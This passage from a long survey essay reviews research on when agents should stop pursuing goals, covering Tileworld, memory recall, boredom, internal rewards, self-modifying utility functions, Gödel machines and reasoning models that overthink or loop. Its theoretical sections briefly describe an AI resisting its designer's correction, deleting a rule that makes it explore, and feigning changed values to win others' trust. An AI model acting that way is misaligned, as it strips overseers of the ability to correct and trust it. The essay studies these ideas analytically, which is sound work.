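Martha Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and earned more for tiles that matched a hole's shape. *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports tests of 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks for each combination. More committed agents tended to score higher. The most committed agent had a statistically significant advantage over the least committed one at every rate except the slowest and the fastest.

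This advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked and then shrank, but the least committed agent never came out ahead. Pollack explains that extra thinking does little harm in a slow world because there is time for it. In a faster world, thinking uses scarce time, but ignoring a good opportunity also does more harm. One possible reason the least committed agent never came out ahead is that even Pollack's most committed agent sometimes reconsidered before finishing a plan, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents never did.

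In Tileworld, the scoring rule stayed the same throughout each run, and agents could still abandon one hole for another. An agent can therefore drop a task without replacing its utility function. But every plan in Tileworld takes a limited amount of work. An agent that always finished its current plan before reconsidering would never move on from a task that never ended.

### Giving up on a memory

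When we try to remember a word, it may come in a moment or not at all. In *Optimal Metacognitive Control of Memory Recall*, Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) treat deciding when to give up as a stopping problem. In their model, progress toward recalling a word rises and falls at random, but on average it rises faster for stronger memories. The word comes to mind when progress reaches a threshold. The person doesn't know how strong the memory is, so they estimate its strength from the progress so far. This estimate corresponds to the feeling of knowing a word that won't quite come.

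Suppose the threshold is 1, and the person has little idea beforehand how strong the memory is. If progress has reached 0.4 after one second, recalling the word should take about another 1.5 seconds. If progress has reached only 0.05, it should take about another 19 seconds. Searching takes time and effort, so the person may do best to continue in the first case and give up in the second.

The model predicts that people will recall stronger memories faster but take longer to give up on them. People can soon tell that a very weak memory is hopeless, while a moderately strong one leaves them unsure for longer. Earlier studies found this pattern, but they relied on judgments people made after they had stopped searching. People may have felt they knew an answer because they had spent a long time looking for it.

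Callaway and colleagues therefore measured the strength of each memory before the main test. In their first experiment, people saw 40 pictures, each paired with a word, for two seconds at a time. They then tried twice to recall each word. In the final round, they had 15 seconds to recall each word or skip it. They earned 3 cents for a correct answer and lost 1 cent for a wrong one. In every case, they also received a tenth of a cent for each second left. Leaving aside mental effort, searching for one more second was worthwhile if it had more than about a 1 in 30 chance of producing the word.

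The analysis covered 506 people and excluded 106 others who had given almost no answers in the final round. The results matched the model's main predictions about which words people would recall quickly and which they would abandon quickly, though the numerical fit was moderate. In a second experiment, people could choose which of two words to search for, and they prioritized the stronger memory.

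The payment rule stayed the same while people searched, so the model can explain why they gave up without assuming that they stopped wanting the reward. Like the machine that abandons its proof search after 139 units of time, they could stop without knowing whether they were about to succeed. However, the experiment had a time limit, so nobody could search forever.

### Boredom and fatigue as opportunity costs

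Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, propose that boredom and fatigue both help people maximize long-term reward. Boredom reflects the value of exploring something else, while fatigue reflects the value of pausing to process what one already knows, for instance by mentally replaying recent events. On this account, fatigue shifts people from acting to more computation.

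They write the value of an action as

Q_VOI = Q + VOI

Q is the reward a person expects from the action given what they know now. VOI, the value of information, is how much the person's later choices would improve because of what they learn from the action. A person has little left to learn from a well-practiced task, while their knowledge of the alternatives may be going out of date.

They illustrate this with two slot machines. One always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and each round its payout rises or falls by 1 with equal probability, whether or not anyone plays it. Its average payout is always 0, but the range of possible payouts widens.

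Suppose a player who has used only the steady machine has two rounds left. Staying with it will pay 2 in total. Trying the other machine gives up 1 on average this round, but lets the player use the better machine in the last round. After two changes, the other machine has a 25% chance of paying more than 1, and trying it raises the last round's expected payout by only 0.25. After 14 changes, the chance is 40% and the expected gain is 1.07, so trying it is worthwhile. The player's best choice has changed, even though the steady machine pays the same and the player still wants only the highest total.

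Agrawal and colleagues cite experiments in which Geana and colleagues asked people to predict numbers. In one task, the numbers clustered around an average that people could learn. In another, the numbers were random, and in a third, people were shown the answer in advance. When people could switch freely between tasks, they spent the most time on the one they could learn from, even though the one with the answers shown paid more.

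This result could mean that people seek information because it usually helps them later, even if it didn't in this experiment, or that they enjoy learning for its own sake. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* leaves the same question open. Its participants avoided the more monotonous of two options, and the variety of what they had experienced helped predict their choices.

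In another of Geana's experiments, people found a gambling task more boring if they expected a more interesting task afterward, even though they couldn't switch to it early. Other experiments give the opportunity-cost account less support. Raising the payment for an alternative task did not change how people rated or performed their current one. Making the alternative more enjoyable changed how they rated the current task, but not their speed or accuracy.

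Feelings that usually direct thought well can also keep a person returning to the same thoughts. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people with post-traumatic stress disorder may relive an event because a generally sensible rule for choosing which memories to replay is responding to an extreme experience. If so, a mind whose values can change may still get stuck on the same thoughts.

### Boredom as a regulator

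Danckert and Elpidorou (*In search of boredom*) doubt that opportunity costs fully explain boredom. Rising effort and fatigue can also signal that something else would be a better use of time, but they feel different from boredom. And people who are easily bored often fail to start anything better.

They propose instead that people monitor how mentally engaged they are and compare this with the range they want, and that boredom signals a gap between the two. A task can be boring because it is too easy, too hard or seemingly meaningless.

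In one experiment, some people sat in an empty room and others in a room with a half-finished Lego model and other activities they weren't allowed to touch. The second group reported more boredom. This fits the opportunity-cost account, since better activities were in plain sight. But Danckert and Elpidorou point out that the objects may also have raised people's expectations of how engaged they would be.

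A regulator of this kind works like a thermostat, which turns the heating on and off while its target temperature stays the same. Boredom could likewise make a person change activities while their desired level of engagement stays the same. But the target can change too. Danckert and Elpidorou think past experience helps set it, which may be why some people find so few activities engaging.

### Wanting variety for its own sake

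Even if boredom evolved because exploring was useful, people may now want variety for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex when they use birth control. An agent that cared only about making paperclips would look for better methods while that seemed worthwhile, and could then repeat the best one it had found forever. Most people would hate to live like that, even if nothing better remained to be found.

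"Won't it realize that its goals are boring?", a page on the website for the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI wouldn't experience boredom by default. Human boredom is a product of our biology and ancestry, so we can't assume that every intelligent mind will have it. A designer who wants an AI to lose interest in fruitless work may have to build that in.

A fixed utility function can include a taste for variety. Suppose the first hour of a puzzle each day is worth 8 to someone, the next 4, then 2, and so on, while an hour of gardening is always worth 3. This person should switch to gardening after two hours and return to the puzzle the next morning, with no change in their utility function.

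In *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019) built boredom into a learning program. They compare the program to someone throwing a ball for a dog. The thrower gets a reward whenever the dog improves at predicting the throws. Once the dog can predict one kind of throw, repeating it earns little, so the thrower tries something new. In their tests, agents with this form of boredom consistently learned better models of their surroundings than other exploring agents.

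The dog is rewarded for improving, so the reward for any particular throw falls as it learns. One could describe this as a change in the agent's values, but the utility function is fixed if it takes into account what the dog has already learned. Whether an agent seems to change its values therefore depends on how much of its history the description includes.

People would also want to keep the limits on this kind of boredom. A parent who tires of singing the same lullaby can choose another without caring less about the child. If boredom could change any value, it might remove the parent's reason for singing at all.

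### What behavior can't tell us

People's values do change. Someone may study mathematics for years because they want to settle a famous question, and later stop caring about the answer. Boredom may sometimes cause this. But if we know only that they quit, we can't tell whether they stopped wanting the answer, lost hope of finding it, or always planned to move on after a few years.

The memory experiments have the same limitation. A model in which the desire to recall a word fades as progress slows could predict the same choices as one in which only the estimated chance of success falls. Callaway and colleagues show that people give up in roughly the way that a constant reward would justify, so a change in values isn't needed to explain their behavior, but the result doesn't rule one out.

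How someone reacts when circumstances change can help show whether giving up on a problem changed their goals. A mathematician who gave up on a famous conjecture years ago but is thrilled when someone else proves it probably never stopped wanting to know the answer, since someone who had stopped caring would have no reason to read about the proof. This test is imperfect, because the news could revive an interest that had disappeared.

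One could also ask people before they start whether they would want to continue after six months without progress. If they say no and then quit at six months, they are following preferences they already had. If they say yes and would give something up to keep themselves from quitting later, but then quit without having learned anything unexpected, a change in values is more likely. The experiments on boredom and memory described here didn't ask people to choose in advance.

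## Can an agent with limited computing power do better by adopting other goals?

A chess beginner who can look only two moves ahead will rarely see a checkmate. If the beginner looks only for checkmate, most moves will seem equally good. Trying to win pieces gives the beginner a nearer goal and leads to more checkmates. This suggests a better argument for goal change than Clark's. An agent with too little computing power to directly pursue what it values might get more of it by valuing something else.

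### A different reward for a limited planner

Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010) tested this idea in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from experience which actions bring it reward. Designers usually reward the program for exactly what they want. Sorg and colleagues separated the objective reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the internal reward, which the program tries to get.

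Their first program controls a simulated bird on a grid of nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can see the worm, but may need to plan eight steps ahead to get it.

Suppose the bird plans three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away. If only eating brings a reward, every plan the bird can consider is worth 0, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird hasn't taken lately:

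bonus = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action on that square. Repeating an action immediately earns nothing, while repeating one from 10 steps ago earns 0.9. The bonus leads the bird to search the corridors systematically, which soon brings it close enough to the worm to plan the rest of the way.

Sorg and colleagues looked for the best mix of the two rewards at each planning depth. By the designer's standard, this mix never did worse than the objective reward alone, and in some cases it helped as much as letting the bird plan two steps further. It gave no advantage to a bird that doesn't plan at all, which moves at random whatever its reward, or to one that plans eight or more steps ahead, which already makes the best moves.

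In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square, and didn't remember which corridors it had already checked. In the next two, the bird's model of its surroundings was wrong in one place, either a dark room or a square with a powerful fan. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step:

| Experiment | Random moves | Objective reward | Best internal reward | Agent without the limitation, or best detour |
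|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

At these rates, the hidden-worm bird would eat about two worms in 200,000 steps with the objective reward, 1,200 by moving at random, and 14,900 with the best internal reward. A bird that doesn't remember where it has looked can keep going back to an empty corridor.

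The dark room covers two squares that the bird's location sensor can't tell apart. With the objective reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward included a penalty for being in places where the model's predictions kept failing, so the bird took the longer way around. The reward tuned for the dark room also worked well in the world with the fan, where the bird got 0.0782 worms per step.

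Like Clark's trapped machine, the bird in the dark room pursues a fixed goal by repeating a useless action. The bonus for variety in the other experiments works much like boredom. But undecidability plays no part in these results. The bird's world has only a few squares, and the bird gets stuck because its planning, memory or model is too limited.

A fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a program learns to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rises above a line. The designer wants the tip to get there in as few steps as possible. Rewarding the program for the height of the tip worked better than penalizing it for each step, except when the program represented the arm's position and speed too coarsely to use the height.

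### Did the goals change?

Each of these agents kept one internal reward throughout its run, so even the bird that valued variety had a fixed utility function. The designer chose that function in advance, by counting worms. Choosing an internal reward is therefore a choice of means, like choosing how far ahead the bird should plan, and it is part of the search for a bounded-optimal program. Sorg and colleagues note that evolution takes the designer's place for animals.

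The scores also don't include the work of finding a good reward. In the first experiment, the researchers tested candidate rewards at each planning depth by simulating the bird for 10,000 steps. A bird with too little computing power to find a worm couldn't easily have run these tests itself.

Later methods adjust the internal reward while the agent runs. One that Sorg, Singh and Lewis published later in 2010 repeatedly makes small changes to the internal reward in the direction that seems to raise the objective reward. In 2018, Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh applied a similar idea to neural networks that play Atari games and control simulated robots. This improved performance on most but not all of their tasks. Both methods judge every adjustment by a fixed objective reward.

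### Judging a new utility function by the old one

An agent that can rewrite its own code could replace its utility function. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that such an agent would usually have a reason not to, because it is more likely to achieve its current goals if it keeps them.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that this argument depends on how the agent evaluates its future. They give the example of a chess program that can exploit a bug to replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. Suppose the program plays one game per step and wins half of them, each win is worth 1, and each step counts for 10% less than the one before. If it keeps playing to win, its expected utility is 0.5/0.1 = 5. What it expects from exploiting the bug depends on the kind of agent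 it is:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It expects 10 from the change, so it makes it.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function, but doesn't foresee that the change will affect how it plays. It expects 5 either way, so it might make the change by accident.
- A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but foresees that its future self will stop trying to win. It expects close to 0 from the change, so it doesn't make it.

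Everitt and colleagues call an agent realistic if it foresees the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only rewrite itself in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Omohundro's argument therefore depends on the agent being realistic in this sense.

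Such an agent can cause trouble for its designer by resisting correction, as the Goldbach agent would. If exploring lowers its expected utility, it may also remove a rule that makes it explore.

The theorem assumes an agent that already chooses the best available action, but the simulated birds don't. Suppose the hidden-worm bird could rewrite itself and learned how well birds with other rewards perform. Adopting the best internal reward would raise its score under its current utility function, which counts only worms, from almost nothing to 0.0745 per step. If it can foresee this, both of Everitt's conditions hold, but here they give the bird a reason to replace its utility function. This would be goal change in the strict sense, caused by the bird's limitations.

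But the bird can instead use the new reward to choose its moves, while still judging by the number of worms whether to keep using that reward. The difference would matter if the bird later got a better memory. A bird that remembers where it has looked can eat 0.1153 worms per step, so one that still judged itself by worms would have a reason to drop the bonus for variety. A bird that had replaced its utility function might have no such reason, because the best reward that Sorg and colleagues found for it gives nearly seven times as much weight to variety as to eating.

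An agent that keeps the old standard must store it and sometimes consult it, which takes memory and computation. A poor planner that consults it too often might also wrongly reject a reward that works. If the agent will never get better hardware, replacing the utility function outright could take fewer resources. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) report that Omohundro also allowed for changes when a utility function takes substantial resources to store. They imagine an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once the agent has settled the conjecture, it could save memory by deleting the part that no longer matters, without changing its choices.

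### Changing only with a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical machine that can rewrite any part of its own code. One part of its initial program deals with the outside world, while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility function, and the utility function takes the cost of computing into account. The machine works as follows:

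1. The proof searcher generates a possible change to the code.
2. It looks for a proof that making this change now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine makes the change. Otherwise it keeps its current code and continues searching.

"Leaving the code alone" includes the chance of finding a better change later, so a successful proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The machine therefore doesn't need a separate level of reasoning to decide whether to wait. Some proofs may be easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the new version. The machine uses a version of Levin's universal search to divide its time among methods of finding proofs.

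Undecidability limits this machine, because its axioms may not be enough to prove or disprove that a change would be useful. The machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove is useful.

Suppose a change would raise a Gödel machine's utility from 100 to 200 if a certain mathematical statement is true, and lower it to 90 if the statement is false. An agent that is 95% sure of the statement would expect a utility of 194.5 from the change. If the machine can't prove the change worthwhile, it misses the likely gain and stays at 100, but it can carry on with its work. A designer could fix this by letting the machine act on good evidence as well as proof, which wouldn't require a different utility function.

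The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It may still search forever. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine must prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture, and gets a reward of 1/t if it succeeds at time t. If it has nothing else to gain, it is like the Goldbach agent that discounts later answers. Giving up is never better by its utility function, so the machine can't prove that giving up is better.

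### Changing goals to influence others

An agent can also gain by changing its utility function if others can see the change. Suppose Alice's help would add 10 to an AI's utility, and the AI promises her a reward that would reduce its utility by 3. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gains nothing. If the AI visibly changes its utility function to subtract 5 for breaking a promise, Alice can trust it. She helps, the AI gives her the reward, and it gains 7 by its original utility function.

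Miller and colleagues describe several cases like this. In one, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that makes itself hate receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, unless the other agent has done the same. An agent could likewise deter blackmail by making itself hate to give in.

In most such cases, the change must raise expected utility as measured by the agent's old utility function, the agent must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of its utility function. The agent would do even better if it could keep its old utility function while convincing others that it had changed.

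A series of such changes can defeat the agent's original purpose. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Both agree, because by their shared values the extra thumbtacks make up for having no paperclips. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips, though each change was rational by the utility function it had at the time. It could have prevented this by committing at the start to refuse any later change that was worse by its original utility function.

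These arguments don't depend on undecidability or limited computation, because an agent with unlimited computing power would still need others to trust its promises.

### Is a fixed goal a limit on intelligence?

Some writers reject fixed goals for reasons that have little to do with performance. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) disputes the assumption that an agent's final goal is separate from its beliefs about the world. He argues that a general AI may change its final goal as it learns.

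The agent may come to understand its goal differently. An AI that makes paperclips must decide whether an object still counts as a paperclip when there is no paper left for it to hold. Defining the goal in technical terms doesn't remove the difficulty, because those terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Totschnig grants that a defender of fixed goals can call the goal nominally the same, but he replies that nobody can predict how the AI will interpret it, so in practice the AI decides what its goal is.

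This could help one of Clark's machines. The machine that searched for an objective morality in 1999 might conclude that its question was confused, and stop. But the Goldbach program's question is precise, so understanding the world better wouldn't give it the same reason to stop.

Totschnig also argues that a general AI would know that goals need justification and would adopt only those that seem valid by values it recognizes. This assumes that the AI acts on what it considers justified. An agent built to maximize paperclips could understand every theory of where values come from and still choose whatever produces the most paperclips. Neither of Totschnig's arguments relies on undecidability or limited computation. Even an agent with unlimited computing power would have to revise its beliefs as it observed more of the world.

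Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because this leaves out how an agent comes to have goals. They compare the formation of values to a market in which sellers start with different prices, which gradually converge through the exchange of information. In their view, an intelligence limited to goals given in advance can't be fully general. They acknowledge that a process with no goal set in advance would be hard to put to practical use. Their argument concerns what should count as general intelligence, not what an agent can compute. It also provides no standard for judging whether an agent does better after its goals change.

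Undecidability is central to *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), but Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues begin with a simpler argument. They argue that an agent learns only from data relevant to its purposes, so its performance eventually reaches a ceiling that no amount of computing power can raise. They fear that an agent with a fixed goal will stop developing, whereas Clark feared that it would never stop. But an agent that reaches the ceiling has succeeded by its own standard. For example, a mail sorter that already makes no mistakes would not sort more letters correctly if it adopted the further goal of playing chess.

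They then turn to Gödel's theorem. Suppose an agent tries to settle a question its axioms leave open. Its failed attempt at a proof may reduce the question to smaller ones, at least one of which the axioms also leave open. The agent can accept either answer to that smaller question as a new axiom, and each choice gives it a different, stronger system. No proof in the old system determines which to choose. The agent also can't always tell whether a question is open or it just hasn't found the proof yet, so it may adopt an axiom that contradicts the others. Each new system leaves further questions open, so the process can continue indefinitely.

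This shows why an agent might need new axioms, but it can adopt them without changing its utility function. Hegelich and colleagues link new axioms to new goals by design. A richer language lets their agent state new purposes, and a built-in directive, which is itself a standing goal, requires it to construct them when the old ones stop producing progress.

They also prove that a closed machine with fixed rules can't keep generating new systems that each add irreducible information. Suppose a million bits describe the machine's rules and starting state. A short program could then reproduce its first two million systems from those bits and the number two million. But if each system added at least one bit that couldn't be derived from the earlier ones, describing them all would take at least two million bits, which is more than the program and its input contain. The same limit applies to a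 closed machine that rewrites its goals by a fixed rule. It can overcome the limit only by taking in information from outside, which an agent with a fixed utility function can also do.

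## Do trained reasoning models learn when to stop?

A reasoning model is an AI system that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stops when it produces a token that marks the end. Developers shape this behavior by rewarding some outputs over others during training. Experiments can therefore show whether a fixed reward teaches a model to stop at a sensible point, though the training reward isn't necessarily the model's utility function.

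### Rewarding useful thinking

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a training reward:

reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ log l(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, z the model's written working and l(z) the number of tokens in it. The first two terms measure how much the working raises the probability π that the model gives to the correct answer. The last term is a penalty for the length of the working, weighted by γ.

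Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% with no working, 80% after 50 tokens of working, and 90% after a different attempt of 200 tokens. Compared with the shorter attempt, the longer one gains ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.12 in reward for its higher probability but loses γ ln(200/50) = 1.39γ for its length. The shorter attempt therefore has the higher reward unless γ is below about 0.085.

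De Sabbata and colleagues also tried a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, but the logarithmic penalty made training more stable and gave better results. With a logarithm, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens adds no more to the penalty than going from 100 to 200, so the reward only weakly discourages very long reasoning. The penalty still has no upper limit, so if the reasoning went on forever, the penalty would eventually exceed the reward for any answer.

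The training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes four attempts at each question. If an attempt reaches a wrong answer, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint.
2. The researchers score the attempts and keep the one with the highest reward for each question.
3. They train the original model on the attempts they kept, and use the result to write the next round.

Three small models trained this way wrote 20% to 37% fewer tokens than when trained with two standard methods, at similar accuracy. They also adjusted how much they wrote to the difficulty of the question. Mistral-7B averaged 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones. When the training selected attempts only for correctness, it averaged 149 on hard questions and 98 on easy ones.

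Every training question had a correct answer, so these models learned how long to think about answerable questions but were not trained to stop working on unanswerable ones.

### Thinking longest about questions with no answer

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, tested models on questions that lacked necessary information. Given only "What is the value of a?", the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2. The researchers also removed one number from each of 582 school math problems and checked that nobody could still solve them:

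| Model | Tokens on complete problems | Tokens with a number missing | Declined to answer when a number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 (not a reasoning model) | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

Doubts usually appeared early in the reasoning models' working. In 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses, the working included a doubt that the question was solvable, on average first appearing at the second step. But the responses were about 54 steps long, and most still ended with an answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between reasoning models' internal signals about whether a problem is solvable and the answers they give. A doubt isn't always a good reason to stop, since the same doubt might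 arise about a solvable question. But DeepSeek-R1 rarely reached the right response even after dozens more steps.

This resembles Clark's trap, because the models keep working on a task that can't succeed. They do eventually stop, but too late, and then they guess.

Fan and colleagues suspect that developers had rewarded correct answers without doing enough to limit length. A model that hadn't overthought unsolvable formulas began to do so after training on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to them. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found across 20 datasets that training models to reason made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

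Some models fail to detect that a problem is missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes a model that confidently filled in the missing conditions of a geometry question, probably because it had seen similar contest problems. After training aimed at this fault, the model checked which conditions were missing and declined to answer, in a shorter response.

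### Three rewards compared

Since 2024, researchers have tried several ways to shorten reasoning. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, mention two: subtracting a penalty for length during training, and forcing a model to end its working early while it is writing. Their own method penalizes only the working that comes after a model has noticed that information is missing:

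r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 if the model answers correctly, or correctly declines to answer, and 0 otherwise. The working has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences in total and then correctly declines. Its reward is 0.625. If it had declined after 12 sentences, its reward would have been 0.917.

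A model could also raise this reward by mentioning the gap later. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the working became shorter and the first mention of the gap stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

They trained four small models on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, and compared their reward function with two others. The first rewarded only accuracy, including correctly declining to answer. The second also subtracted 0.0001 for each token beyond a minimum length, so another 1,000 tokens raised the expected reward only if they increased the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

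| Reward | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Tokens on answerable questions | Accuracy lost on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,261 | 1,055 | – |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 1,068 | 2 points |
| Accuracy minus length penalty | 243 | 275 | 9 points |
| Penalty after noticing the gap | 591 | 689 | 3 points |

All three rewards made the models decline unanswerable questions more often. Rewarding correct refusals was enough to teach the models to decline, but they learned to decline quickly only when further thinking lowered the reward. The simple length penalty saved the most tokens but also cut short some useful reasoning.

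Tsvilodub and colleagues then told the models that a task was very important and that they should reason in detail. Models trained with the third reward wrote 354 more tokens on unanswerable questions and 134 more on answerable ones. Higher stakes justify more thinking, but a model that calculated the value of computation wouldn't add the most tokens to unanswerable questions, where thinking could help least. The models may just have been following the instruction to reason in detail.

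### Does the reward become the model's goal?

Each of these rewards stayed fixed throughout training, yet the resulting models stopped at very different points. A fixed objective can therefore produce a system that gives up on hopeless questions, if the objective rewards giving up when that is right and penalizes continued computation.

This is weaker evidence than we would get from an agent that stops because of its fixed utility function. Training scores a model's outputs with a reward and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. After training, the model writes without being scored. A model trained by De Sabbata and colleagues couldn't calculate its reward on a new question, because the formula requires the correct answer.

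A trained reasoning model may have learned habits that usually scored well. In a test on school subjects, one of De Sabbata's models shortened its reasoning by 35% in US history, where written reasoning seemed to do more harm than good, but by only 12% in mathematics, where it helped. The model might estimate how useful further thinking would be, or it might just write less when a question looks like history. A habit can be enough, as in Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, whose designers work out in advance how long it should spend on each letter.

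### Why models get stuck in loops

Some reasoning models repeat the same text until they reach a token limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on problems from a US high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it repeated some sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

The models looped most often when they always chose the most probable next token. One model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a related model with 32 billion. Another small model looped in 30%, while the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in 4%. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

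Pipis and colleagues trace the loops to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The smaller model can't distinguish the correct step from nine other plausible ones, so it learns to give each of the ten a probability of 7%, while restating the fact keeps its 30%. If it always chooses the most probable option, it restates the fact, makes no progress, and restates the fact again. The repetition then makes further repetition more probable. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this effect in small models trained from scratch on a path-finding puzzle.

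Two of their findings suggest that the loops are faults in text generation. When the larger model took over just before the smaller model began to loop, it avoided the loop and made progress on the same problem. Adding randomness to the choice of tokens also removed most loops, even though it doesn't give a model new goals. However, the randomness didn't correct the underlying errors, and the small models still wrote much longer responses than the large one.

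*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi. The worst model looped on 62% of them but on only 7% of contest problems. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5% of the 700 tasks when it reasoned first and 7% when it didn't, so reasoning doesn't always make loops more likely.

Models often began repeating statements in a loop when they could neither solve a problem nor produce an answer. They wrote "Wait" and "But" more and more often, and restated the same idea in different words before repeating whole sentences exactly. Duan and colleagues distinguished looping from normal reasoning with about 99% accuracy using a model's internal activity. They also built a warning system that adds up small changes in this activity and predicts a loop when the total grows large. It works like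 the separate watching process that Powell suggested to Clark, and it doesn't have to be right every time, because a false alarm only interrupts one attempt.

### Giving up on unsolved mathematics

Loops were rare when more recent models attempted problems that mostly had no known solution. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 113 problems whose answers a computer can check. Loops occurred in 1.0% of responses from DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.9% from GLM 5.1 and none from Kimi K2.6.

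Some models also used fewer tokens on harder problems. In failed attempts, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 79,100 tokens on problems that people had already solved and 54,800 on problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough. Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 101,700 to 73,900, while Kimi K2.6's rose slightly, from 60,900 to 64,100. DeepSeek's limit was 128,000 tokens, so most of its failed attempts on the hardest problems must have ended before reaching it.

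The three models whose reasoning Wang and colleagues could read also switched approaches more often on harder problems. The researchers suggest, as the simplest explanation, that models give up on each approach sooner. That would make sense if further work was unlikely to succeed, but the models may also have been settling for guesses, since the task required them to submit something. In one attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that it had to accept that it couldn't find the formula, then submitted a guess. It also wrote as if it were short of time, though its instructions mentioned no time limit.

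The results might look different if the models had been allowed to submit nothing, or had faced a penalty for wrong answers.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In October 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on a much larger collection of open problems and published the results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

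The run produced solutions or progress on 372 problems (about 9%). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result.

OpenAI spread a limited effort over many problems and accepted that most attempts would fail, so it didn't need to know in advance which problems the model could solve, or whether the usual axioms could settle them all. If every attempt had used three hours, the total would have been 12,000 hours, enough to work on one problem for 16 months.

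Deciding what to do next is harder. A second attempt at the remaining 3,600 or so problems would solve about 340 more if every problem had the same 9% chance on each attempt, but none if the first attempt had already solved every problem the model could solve. A small trial on some of the unsolved problems would help distinguish these cases.

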